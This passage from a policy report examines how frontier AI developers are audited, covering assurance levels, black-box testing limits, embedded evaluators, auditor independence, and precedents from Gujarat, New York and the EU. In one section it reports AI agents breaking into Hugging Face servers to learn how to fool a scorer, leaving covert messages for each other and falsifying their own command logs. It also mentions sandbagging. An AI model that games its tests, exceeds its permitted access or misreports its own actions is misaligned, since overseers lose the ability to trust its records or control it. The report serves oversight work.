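A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or a developer may train on the test questions. One defence is to keep the questions secret from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot between Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. In another trial, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware to protect both the model and the test, but Brundage and colleagues note that this work covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

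An auditor's wording should match the evidence. For example, an auditor can defend the finding "We found no sign in three weeks of testing that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack", but that testing would not support the much stronger claim "The model cannot help with cyberattacks".

An audit report should give the audit's scope, the exclusions and the reasons for them, and the auditor's reasoning and level of confidence. Developers usually see a draft, which lets them correct factual errors but also gives them a chance to press for gentler language. Brundage and colleagues suggest documenting the developer's responses so that readers can see what it objected to and how the auditor reacted.

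Finally, someone has to check whether the developer fixes the problems and whether the finding still holds afterward, which an auditor can do only if it stays involved after delivering its report. For example, METR reviewed the February 11, 2026 version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised version that it received on March 3. It promised another update if the published text differed in ways that materially affected its opinions (METR, 2026).

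### What black-box access leaves out

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, much as a customer can. Gray-box access also lets the auditor see some of the model's internals, and white-box access lets the auditor see all of them, including the weights and the calculations that produce each answer. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues.

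Black-box tests are good at showing that a problem exists. If a model writes working malware for an auditor, the auditor can report this without access to the model's weights. Showing that a problem doesn't exist is far harder. Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 requests to Large's model and sees no dangerous answers. Even if those requests were a random sample of real use, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that handles a million similar requests a day would give about 1,000 dangerous answers. The rate could be higher for attackers, because they search for the rare prompts that work.

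If a model refuses to help with a biological weapon, a black-box auditor can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters if someone steals the weights or gets around the filter. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors need a version of the model without its safeguards to estimate the worst case. Auditors may also need access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging, since a model that hides an ability can give the same answers as one that lacks it.

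A black-box auditor also can't be sure that the model being tested is the one customers use. Large could provide a version with stricter filters, or change the filters a week later with no intent to mislead. And the model's answers don't show whether staff followed the company's procedures.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences visible. Each level describes how confident readers can be in the auditor's conclusion. A level is not a grade for the developer, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

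| Level | Time | Typical access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, the model's written reasoning, some internal documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, deliberate concealment |
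| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems, samples of training and test logs, safety cases, decision records, staff in several departments | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, and broken promises in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment, secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring, compromised hardware |
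| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The main change from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is that the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence instead of taking the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor also checks that the model under examination is the one customers use, but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Someone who suspects fraud would need at least AAL-3, and AAL-4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

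Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They very loosely estimate the cost of an audit at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. When they wrote, they considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027, if developers and funders invested in the necessary tools.

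By their own account, nobody could yet perform an audit that would catch a developer determined to deceive the auditor. A regulator that accepts a favourable audit as conclusive would therefore be trusting the developer's honesty as well as the auditor's skill.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models and data. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) answers seven questions about what the agents did and why, which the investigators had agreed on with OpenAI. The investigation was not an audit in the sense used here, because it made no finding on whether OpenAI had met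 a requirement, but the investigators faced most of the difficulties that an auditor would.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, beginning on July 29. OpenAI invited them back twice in August to deal with gaps in the data, which brought the total to six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent to each other. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the material. The investigators valued this use at roughly $400,000, which is within the range that Brundage and colleagues give for the cost of a whole audit at AAL-1.

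The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to capture a piece of data. The exercises' designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into by the intended method. Some agents stuck on impossible tasks found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

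Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to generate the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any that had cheated. As the investigators understood it, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

The agents also learned to falsify their own records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent ran one command while making it appear that it had run another. All the cases the investigators noticed were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. This is a problem for auditors generally, because they treat logs as some of their best evidence. Auditors of AI agents have to consider whether the agents altered the records, as well as whether managers did.

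Extra time gave the investigators much better evidence and let them check how complete it was. During their first two visits they had worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, which OpenAI had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test whether this set was complete, they took 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

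By agreement, Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the attackers had got into OpenAI's systems, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. They also did not study how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Nearly all the material they read dated from July 7 to 13, although OpenAI had disclosed that agents were using unauthorised message boards from May and compromised OpenAI's infrastructure after July 13. OpenAI published a separate 37-page report on the same day, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted. The investigators did not see that report in advance or check its claims.

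The investigators also couldn't run experiments on the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

Most transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, one of which left out a large amount of data, and they tended to accept the attackers' view of events. The investigators saw no sign that the agents were deliberately lying, but they weren't confident that they would have detected it. More money alone would not have solved this problem, because there weren't enough people who could check the agents' work.

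OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases noted in the report. They also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and argued that, after a sufficiently severe incident, the law should force companies to accept investigators with the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash.

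The investigation gave the public a detailed account of the attack, with more credibility than OpenAI could have given it alone. It provided almost no evidence on whether OpenAI had become safer since the attack, because the investigators had agreed not to examine this.

### Why findings age

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. This can happen when the developer releases a new model, but also when it gives the existing model access to a web browser, relaxes a filter that annoyed customers, or sends some requests to a cheaper model.

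METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows how quickly this can happen. It covered a risk report from February 2026 and applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It explicitly excluded Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model that was Anthropic's most capable.

Audit findings about compliance tend to stay informative for longer than findings about safety. Suppose Large releases a new model every month and an auditor reports each March on the previous calendar year. By publication, Large has released at least two models that the auditor never examined. If the staff and procedures haven't changed, a finding that Large ran every promised test last year gives some reason to expect the same this year. But a finding that December's model could not help to build a biological weapon doesn't establish the same about a more capable successor.

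Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. An auditor might examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident when it happens, and use automatic monitoring for settings that change daily. Each finding would list the conditions on which it depends and would lapse when one no longer held. The field has not agreed on which changes should cancel a finding. If every update did, a developer would almost never have a valid one, but if only a new model did, the finding would still stand after the developer gave an old model dangerous new tools.

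### Evaluators who stay

Instead of having outside evaluators visit once a year, a developer can let them work inside the company continuously. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company. Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. One difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority, whereas embedded evaluators are there at the company's invitation.

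Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or legally privileged material, and they usually cannot see the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators work under more restrictive terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

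This arrangement goes well beyond a typical audit at AAL-1. It is probably closest to AAL-2, since the evaluators have broad internal access but lack the unlimited authority that AAL-3 requires. How much they learn will depend on whether staff treat them as colleagues. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with someone working on alignment risks.

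OpenAI's programme, announced on November 16, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes their terms. Apollo has a team of six for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to study how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to an audit.

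Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She argued that conversations with staff help evaluators to find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts the terms with METR's own ideal, under which evaluators would have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. (The magazine's parent organisation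 has sued OpenAI.)

Some of the restrictions are less severe than they sound. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

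Continuous presence has an advantage over a yearly audit because evaluators can watch a decision being made and question the people involved while they still remember it. A yearly auditor may find only an approval form. But having evaluators in its offices isn't enough to show that a company complies. Someone still has to set criteria and state whether the company met them, and a yearly audit does this on a fixed schedule, so readers can compare results from year to year. Zvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the main thing an auditor in Illinois will have to determine.

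## Whether auditors are independent and able enough to be relied on

The auditors now available to frontier AI developers are only partly independent, because the developer chooses them, controls most of what they see and often pays them. A large experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that auditors in this position can produce very inaccurate reports, and that changing who selects and pays them corrects much of the inaccuracy. Auditors' ability is also limited, since only a handful of organisations have examined a frontier developer from the inside.

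### What independence and competence mean

An auditor is financially independent if its income doesn't depend on pleasing the company it examines. An auditor lacks this independence if it owns shares in Large and, to a lesser degree, if it earns half its revenue from Large. An auditor is organisationally independent if the developer doesn't control it or share a business with it. An auditor has independence of judgement if it decides for itself what to test, how to weigh the results and what to write.

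An auditor can be independent in one way but not in others. For example, METR took no payment for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but it agreed on its questions with OpenAI beforehand and let the company make redactions.

Legal definitions tend to be narrower. Anthropic's proposed regulatory framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, counts an evaluator as independent if it has no financial interest in the developer and its reviewers have no major conflicts of interest. This leaves open whether the evaluator's fee counts as a financial interest. An early version of AB 1405, California's law on AI auditors, explicitly exempted audit fees, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Nobody could sell an audit without such an exemption, but the exemption leaves the most common conflict of interest in place.

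Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may well do the job honestly, but if it reports only minor problems, outsiders will struggle to tell whether Anthropic did well or Accenture was protecting a partner.

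A competent auditor has the knowledge, staff and tools to notice what is wrong. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology call for experts in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, and for auditors to examine a company's internal incentives as well as its technology, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Competence can conflict with independence. Many of the people who best understand how to train frontier models learned at a frontier developer, and they may still own shares in that company or hope to work there again.

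### How pressure works without fraud

A client can influence an audit even if the auditor never lies. Suppose a developer pays an audit firm $1 million a year, a fifth of the firm's revenue. The firm's staff will face dozens of questions with more than one reasonable answer, such as whether a test counts if the developer ran it on last week's version of the model, or whether two missing approvals are a material departure from the framework or a clerical slip. If the staff give the developer the benefit of the doubt each time, they may be able to defend every sentence of a report that is much too favorable overall.

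Even if no auditor yields to pressure, developers can also get lenient audits by choosing lenient auditors. Suppose Large's procedures have a weakness that 60% of competent auditors would report and 40% would honestly consider minor. An auditor picked at random has a 40% chance of giving Large a clean report. But if Large can sound out five auditors before hiring one, the chance that at least one of them considers the weakness minor is 92%. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business, where bond sellers before the 2008 financial crisis could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

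Developers can withhold access as well as money. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will want to keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Evaluators have also told Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan that they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. A rule about fees would not remove this pressure, because an unpaid evaluator also needs access.

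However, evaluators that criticize a developer don't always lose their role. METR publicly criticized Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, and Anthropic still gave METR's staff internal access in October. But this is a single case, and outsiders cannot see the criticisms that evaluators decided to leave out.

Pressure may also affect the employees an auditor needs to interview. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what a spokesperson called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, even an independent auditor would learn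 less from interviews at OpenAI.

These problems do not make an outside audit worse than a purely internal review. An employee who criticises a product before its launch could lose their job, but an audit firm risks losing only one client. The Center for Democracy and Technology accordingly argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest. It is harder to tell how far auditors can be trusted without further checks, and the best evidence comes from fields other than AI.

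### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

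The experiment lasted two years and involved 473 factories. The economists randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had several parts:

- The experimenters assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the factory.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of sites to repeat the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
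- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

The economists also obtained independent measurements at factories under the old system, so they could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke, but 59% actually did. Taken at face value, these figures mean that more than half of the factories that passed their audits were breaking the law.

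Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The economists found a similar improvement when they compared each auditor's work under the two systems, which suggests that auditors responded to the new incentives and that the result didn't depend on replacing dishonest people with honest ones. Factories under the new system reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall relative to the differences between factories, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

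### What carries over from smokestacks to AI

Auditors in Gujarat risked losing a customer if they reported a violation, and AI evaluators describe a similar worry about losing access and contracts. The effect is probably smaller for AI evaluators. Many are nonprofits whose staff chose the work because they worry about AI, and journalists and other researchers read their reports closely, whereas few people outside the regulator would have read a report on a textile factory's emissions.

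Back-checking is harder for AI audits than for pollution audits, where a technician can put a probe into the same chimney and see whether the auditor's number was about right. Some parts of an AI audit can be checked this way, such as whether Large's release records contain the promised approvals. A regulator that rechecked a random fifth of an auditor's findings would have about a 67% chance of rechecking at least one of five falsified findings. But if two competent auditors disagree about whether Large's evidence on cyberattacks is adequate, neither has necessarily done anything wrong, so a regulator could not punish one because the other disagreed.

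Random assignment works best when auditors are interchangeable. A trained technician can measure emissions at almost any factory, but an auditor may need months to understand how one AI developer stores its logs and trains its models. Frequent reassignment would waste that knowledge. A regulator could compromise by assigning an auditor to one developer for several years and then moving it to another.

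The experiment also tested the changes together, so it doesn't show that random assignment would have worked without central payment, or that either would have worked without back-checks. A lawmaker who adopted only the cheapest change could not expect the same results. The factories presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. An accurate report on Large would have less effect if the only possible consequence was a small fine.

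### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is one of the first laws to require audits of commercial algorithms. Employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tools.

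The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool after a poor result but might then face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. These low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law, because a tool falls under the law only if it largely replaces human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, might have interpreted the definition narrowly, or might be ignoring the law. Wright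 and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell which explanation is true.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. Hiring tools may be mostly fair by this measure, but Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the result, since a company with a bad audit has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. If so, the public record would be misleading even if every auditor were honest and competent.

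For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. They concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime, partly because it did not clearly define who counts as an independent auditor. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed from employers and software vendors.

The New York State Comptroller, whose office checks the work of public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints about these tools in about two years. It had examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, which misdirected 75% of the calls.

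Illinois avoids part of this problem by defining a large frontier developer by its computing power and revenue. A large developer could not easily claim to fall outside the law, whereas an employer using a hiring tool can. But enforcing an audit requirement still depends on officials who know which companies need an audit and can recognise an inadequate one. The comptroller's review suggests that New York's officials could do neither reliably.

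### The European Union's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act requires much broader audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as TikTok and Google Search. At least once a year, each must pay for an independent audit of its compliance with the Act's duties. These include assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as effects on elections or on children. The Act is a closer parallel to frontier AI law than Local Law 144 is, because the auditor has to judge how a powerful company manages risks that are hard to measure.

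The Act's rules on independence are fairly strict. An auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit, must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor. The platform must also give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the work for the first reports, which platforms published in late 2024. EY, for example, audited both Google and Meta.

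The reports give readers considerably more information than a pass or fail. For each duty in the law, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", describes the procedures behind it and recommends changes unless the conclusion is fully positive. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform must then explain publicly how it will respond, or why it won't.

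The published reports are much less informative about whether the platforms are safe. The Act requires measures against systemic risk to be reasonable, proportionate and effective, but it has no agreed scale for measuring any of these. Under the European Commission's audit rules, the platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can reject a weak benchmark but may have no accepted alternative. A positive conclusion may therefore mean that a platform carefully assessed the risks to children, without showing parents how much harmful material children saw. The platform can also remove confidential information from the public version, although the Commission receives the full report.

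The Commission doesn't treat the audits as conclusive. It began investigating X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 without waiting for a report from an auditor hired by X, and it announced preliminary findings against the company in July 2024, months before the first audit reports appeared. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly over its paid blue checkmarks and its database of advertisements.

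Mandates of this kind can also discourage thorough work. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations that commission an assessment only to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, in contrast, argues that strong legal requirements prevent companies from testing for show. The European and New York audits suggest that an audit's thoroughness depends heavily on what the law requires. New York's law requires a few ratios, which the audits provide, while the European law requires a reasoned conclusion on every duty.

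### California's rules for auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors, though it doesn't require developers to hire them. From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from selling or conducting audits of the controls that companies need in order to comply with state AI law.

Mondaq, a site that publishes commentary by law firms, summarises the rules. An auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work, or examine a company if any financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who, within the previous 12 months, was responsible for the same subject at the audited company. If Large's head of safety testing left for an audit firm in March, she could not audit Large's safety testing that summer.

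According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the early version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job at a company within 12 months of auditing it. An auditor who hopes to be hired by the company she is auditing has a reason to be lenient. Mondaq's summary of the final law mentions only the restriction on a company's former employees.

Each audit report must explain the audit's limitations and state whether the company followed its internal safety standards. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would let investigators re-examine a favourable audit after a disaster. The Government Operations Agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. But registration is weak evidence of skill, because auditors mainly have to describe their services, qualifications and procedures.

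SB 813, which adds independent verification organisations as a higher tier, prohibits pay that depends on the result of an audit. A developer therefore cannot offer a bonus for a favourable finding, though it can still hire a different auditor the next year. Once designated, these organisations must report annually on their methods and on any funding that bears on their independence.

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sped up this work after AI agents repeatedly defeated security controls. The agency must now publish its criteria for designating independent verification organizations by May 1, 2027, eight months before the law's deadline. It must also open the registry of auditors in 2027, but Mondaq gives both May 1 and December 1 as the date.

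The expert panel's November 2026 recommendations go further. They include licensing these organisations and perhaps having the state assign them to developers. CalMatters reports that California could revoke the licences of organisations that lost their independence or technical skill. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings.

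These measures cover some parts of the Gujarat system and leave out others.

| Part of the Gujarat system | California's 2026 laws | Proposals of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the audited firm assigns the auditor | No | The state should consider it |
| A central fund pays a fixed fee | No, but pay may not depend on the result | No, developers would still pay fees |
| Independent people repeat some of the auditor's work | No routine checks, but the state can investigate violations | No routine checks reported, but the state would see unredacted findings |
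| Accurate auditors earn more | No | No, but poor ones could lose their licences |

Licensing gives auditors a reason not to approve a dangerous model to please Large, because they might lose the right to audit anyone. But the threat works only if the state has the expertise to recognise a bad audit. Officials may also hesitate to revoke a licence when few other auditors could take over the work.

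State assignment would do more to reduce the pressure that Saurous described. If Large could not choose its auditor, the auditor would not need to compete for Large's approval. But the state could misuse its power to assign auditors, for example by sending the toughest ones to companies that had criticised the governor. Random assignment among qualified auditors would reduce this danger.

The main gap in auditors' independence is how they are paid. Siegel-Singh suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed. A voluntary pool would make each auditor less dependent on a single developer, but the contributing companies could still cut the funding together if they disliked the results. A compulsory levy would avoid this. The panel proposed a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors, but the money would fund CalCompute,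 a planned public computing service, rather than audits.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators proposed other safeguards in a letter in September 2026. They urged developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, and to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. Using several groups would work somewhat like a back-check, because a group that missed an obvious problem would risk embarrassment if another group reported it.

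Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass legislation based on the panel's recommendations within 30 days, before he left office. Members of Congress have proposed similar controls. A bipartisan House bill from July 2026 would have the US Department of Commerce accredit the auditors who examine the most powerful models, according to *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* in The Straits Times.

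### Who could do the work

Better rules won't help if too few people can carry out the audits. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups made this objection in a letter opposing AB 1405. They called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, called the ecosystem "nascent" and preferred impact assessments, which companies typically do themselves.

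Trade groups whose members would have to pay for audits have an interest in this conclusion, but much of the description is accurate. At least six outside organisations, including METR and Accenture's Faculty, have agreed to assess some part of OpenAI's or Anthropic's work, and AVERI has a pilot with Google. Other firms test models from outside, and government institutes have considerable expertise. But no organisation has yet completed a full audit of a frontier developer and its safety practices, so nobody knows how many could do one.

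The number of people needed may be smaller than the letter implies. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI took six people four months, or 24 person-months. If all six companies that signed the White House accord needed the same amount of work each year, 12 full-time specialists could do it. A full audit might take five times as much work, or about 60 specialists. An accounting firm could find that many people in one office, but it is difficult to find 60 who understand frontier AI, will accept an auditor's salary and have no stake in the companies.

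Accounting firms could supply many of the other staff, particularly for checking records and approvals. They have experience of formal audits and rules on conflicts of interest, but they do business with AI developers. PwC announced in 2024 that it would resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to about 470,000 of its employees. If a strict rule barred auditors from having other significant business with the developers they audit, PwC could not audit OpenAI and Deloitte could not audit Anthropic. Because there are so few large accounting firms, a handful of such deals could exclude most of them.

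Supporters of AB 1405 reply that demand for auditors will create supply. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that people move into new markets when they appear, and that a public registry would help. The trade groups' letter is also somewhat inconsistent, because in it they complain that AI auditors have no rules of professional conduct while opposing a bill that would create some.

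Experience elsewhere supports Oakland Privacy on the number of auditors. Firms began auditing hiring tools in New York and platforms in the EU once the law required it. But a mandate creates demand for whatever satisfies the law, and in New York a set of selection rates was enough. If Illinois accepts a review of documents as an audit, developers will probably find plenty of firms to provide one by 2028. They will find fewer that can judge the quality of a test of a model's hacking ability, because a developer that needs only a document review has little reason to pay for that skill.

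Governments can increase the supply more directly. Anthropic's framework proposes public money for new evaluation organisations, along with published standards for their work. Authorities can also recruit experts. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) notes that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. Experts appointed by a public authority don't depend on developers for repeat work, but a government that recruits them competes with private auditors for the same few people.

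## Evidence the developer produces about itself

Auditors work largely from material the developer supplies, so its quality matters whether or not the law requires an audit. This material ranges from a one-line statement of compliance to a long argument that an outsider can check step by step. It deserves the most weight when its claims are specific enough to turn out false, outsiders have a realistic chance of detecting a false claim, and the developer would be penalized for making one. Developers now publish many specific claims, but outsiders can check few of them and the penalties are mostly small.

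### From a bare declaration to a certificate

The weakest form is a bare self-declaration. On its web page *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic reports that it integrates feedback from outside experts into its work on identifying risks, and that METR and two government institutes have tested its models. The institutes could contradict the claim about testing if it were untrue, but the claim about feedback is almost impossible to refute, because a company could make it after reading one expert's comments and changing nothing. A legally required declaration, such as the one a developer signs under the EU's internal control procedure, is stronger because the company is liable for it.

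A published safety framework commits the developer to future conduct. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model reaches the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. Deploying a High model with no safeguards would clearly break the promise. But OpenAI decides what level a model has reached and what counts as sufficient, so people can dispute whether it has kept its promise in other cases. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the model involved appeared to meet OpenAI's own definition of Critical.

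Developers also revise their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary, went through five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. An assessor therefore has to establish which promises applied on the day of a release, though frequent revision may be sensible in a fast-moving field. OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public summary for the EU's code of practice, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. A company with two frameworks could put its stronger promises in the one with less legal force.

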